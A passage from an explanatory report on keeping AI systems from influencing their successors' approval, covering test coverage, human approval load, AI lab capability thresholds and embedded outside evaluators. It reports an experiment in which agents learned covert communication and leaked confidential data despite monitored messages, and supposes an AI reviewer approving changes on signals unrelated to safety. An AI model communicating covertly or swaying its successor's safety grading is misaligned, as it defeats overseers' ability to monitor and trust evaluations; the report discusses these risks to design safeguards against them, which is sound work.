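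The separation can weaken in ways that file permissions don't reveal. Tests designed for the original updater may not cover the kinds of change its successor proposes, so developers should also review the tests when they adopt a new updater. Gong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which agents with fixed weights learned from repeated feedback on their tasks to communicate covertly. The agents leaked confidential information despite explicit restrictions and monitoring of their messages. An AI reviewer that judges the same AI proposer for months might likewise start approving changes based on signals unrelated to safety. Replacing the reviewer from time to time and having people recheck a random sample of its approvals would make this less likely.

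People can fail as approvers too. If the system sends them 200 changes in an eight-hour day, they have less than two and a half minutes for each. Human approval remains meaningful only if most changes don't require it, which is another reason to keep the updater and evaluator small and change them rarely.

### AI laboratories

AI companies face this problem because they use their models to write code, generate training data and grade tests for the next models. By DO-330's logic, a model that writes training data is a tool that could add an error to the product, and a model that grades safety tests is a tool that could fail to detect one. When the same model does both, a flaw in it can pass to its successor and go undetected in the tests.

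In their safety frameworks, the companies address automated AI research mainly through capability thresholds. They revise these frameworks often, and the thresholds below come from versions in force in 2025.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | As much help as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automated AI research, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
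| Anthropic | Full automation of the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | A dramatic acceleration in AI progress |

A model that reaches one of these thresholds needs stronger safeguards. But the thresholds measure how much research a model can do or how fast progress becomes, not whether the model can influence its successor's approval. A model far below both could still write the script that grades its successor's safety test. A company could add a threshold based on what a model can influence, so that a person or an independent tool must verify anything a model contributes to the tests, the grading or the release criteria, however capable the model is.

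Outside evaluators provide some separation. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. It gives its other evaluators less access. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

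Employee-like access matters because an evaluator who sees only a finished model can't tell who wrote its tests. Someone inside the company can read the grading code, ask which parts a model produced, and rerun a sample with other tools. But these evaluators have less power than bank examiners, who report to a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct. The evaluators' main power is to publish, which puts pressure on a company but may come after it has begun using a new model to build the next one. To act as an approver, an evaluator would need to finish before the company begins using the model this way and have the authority to delay that use.
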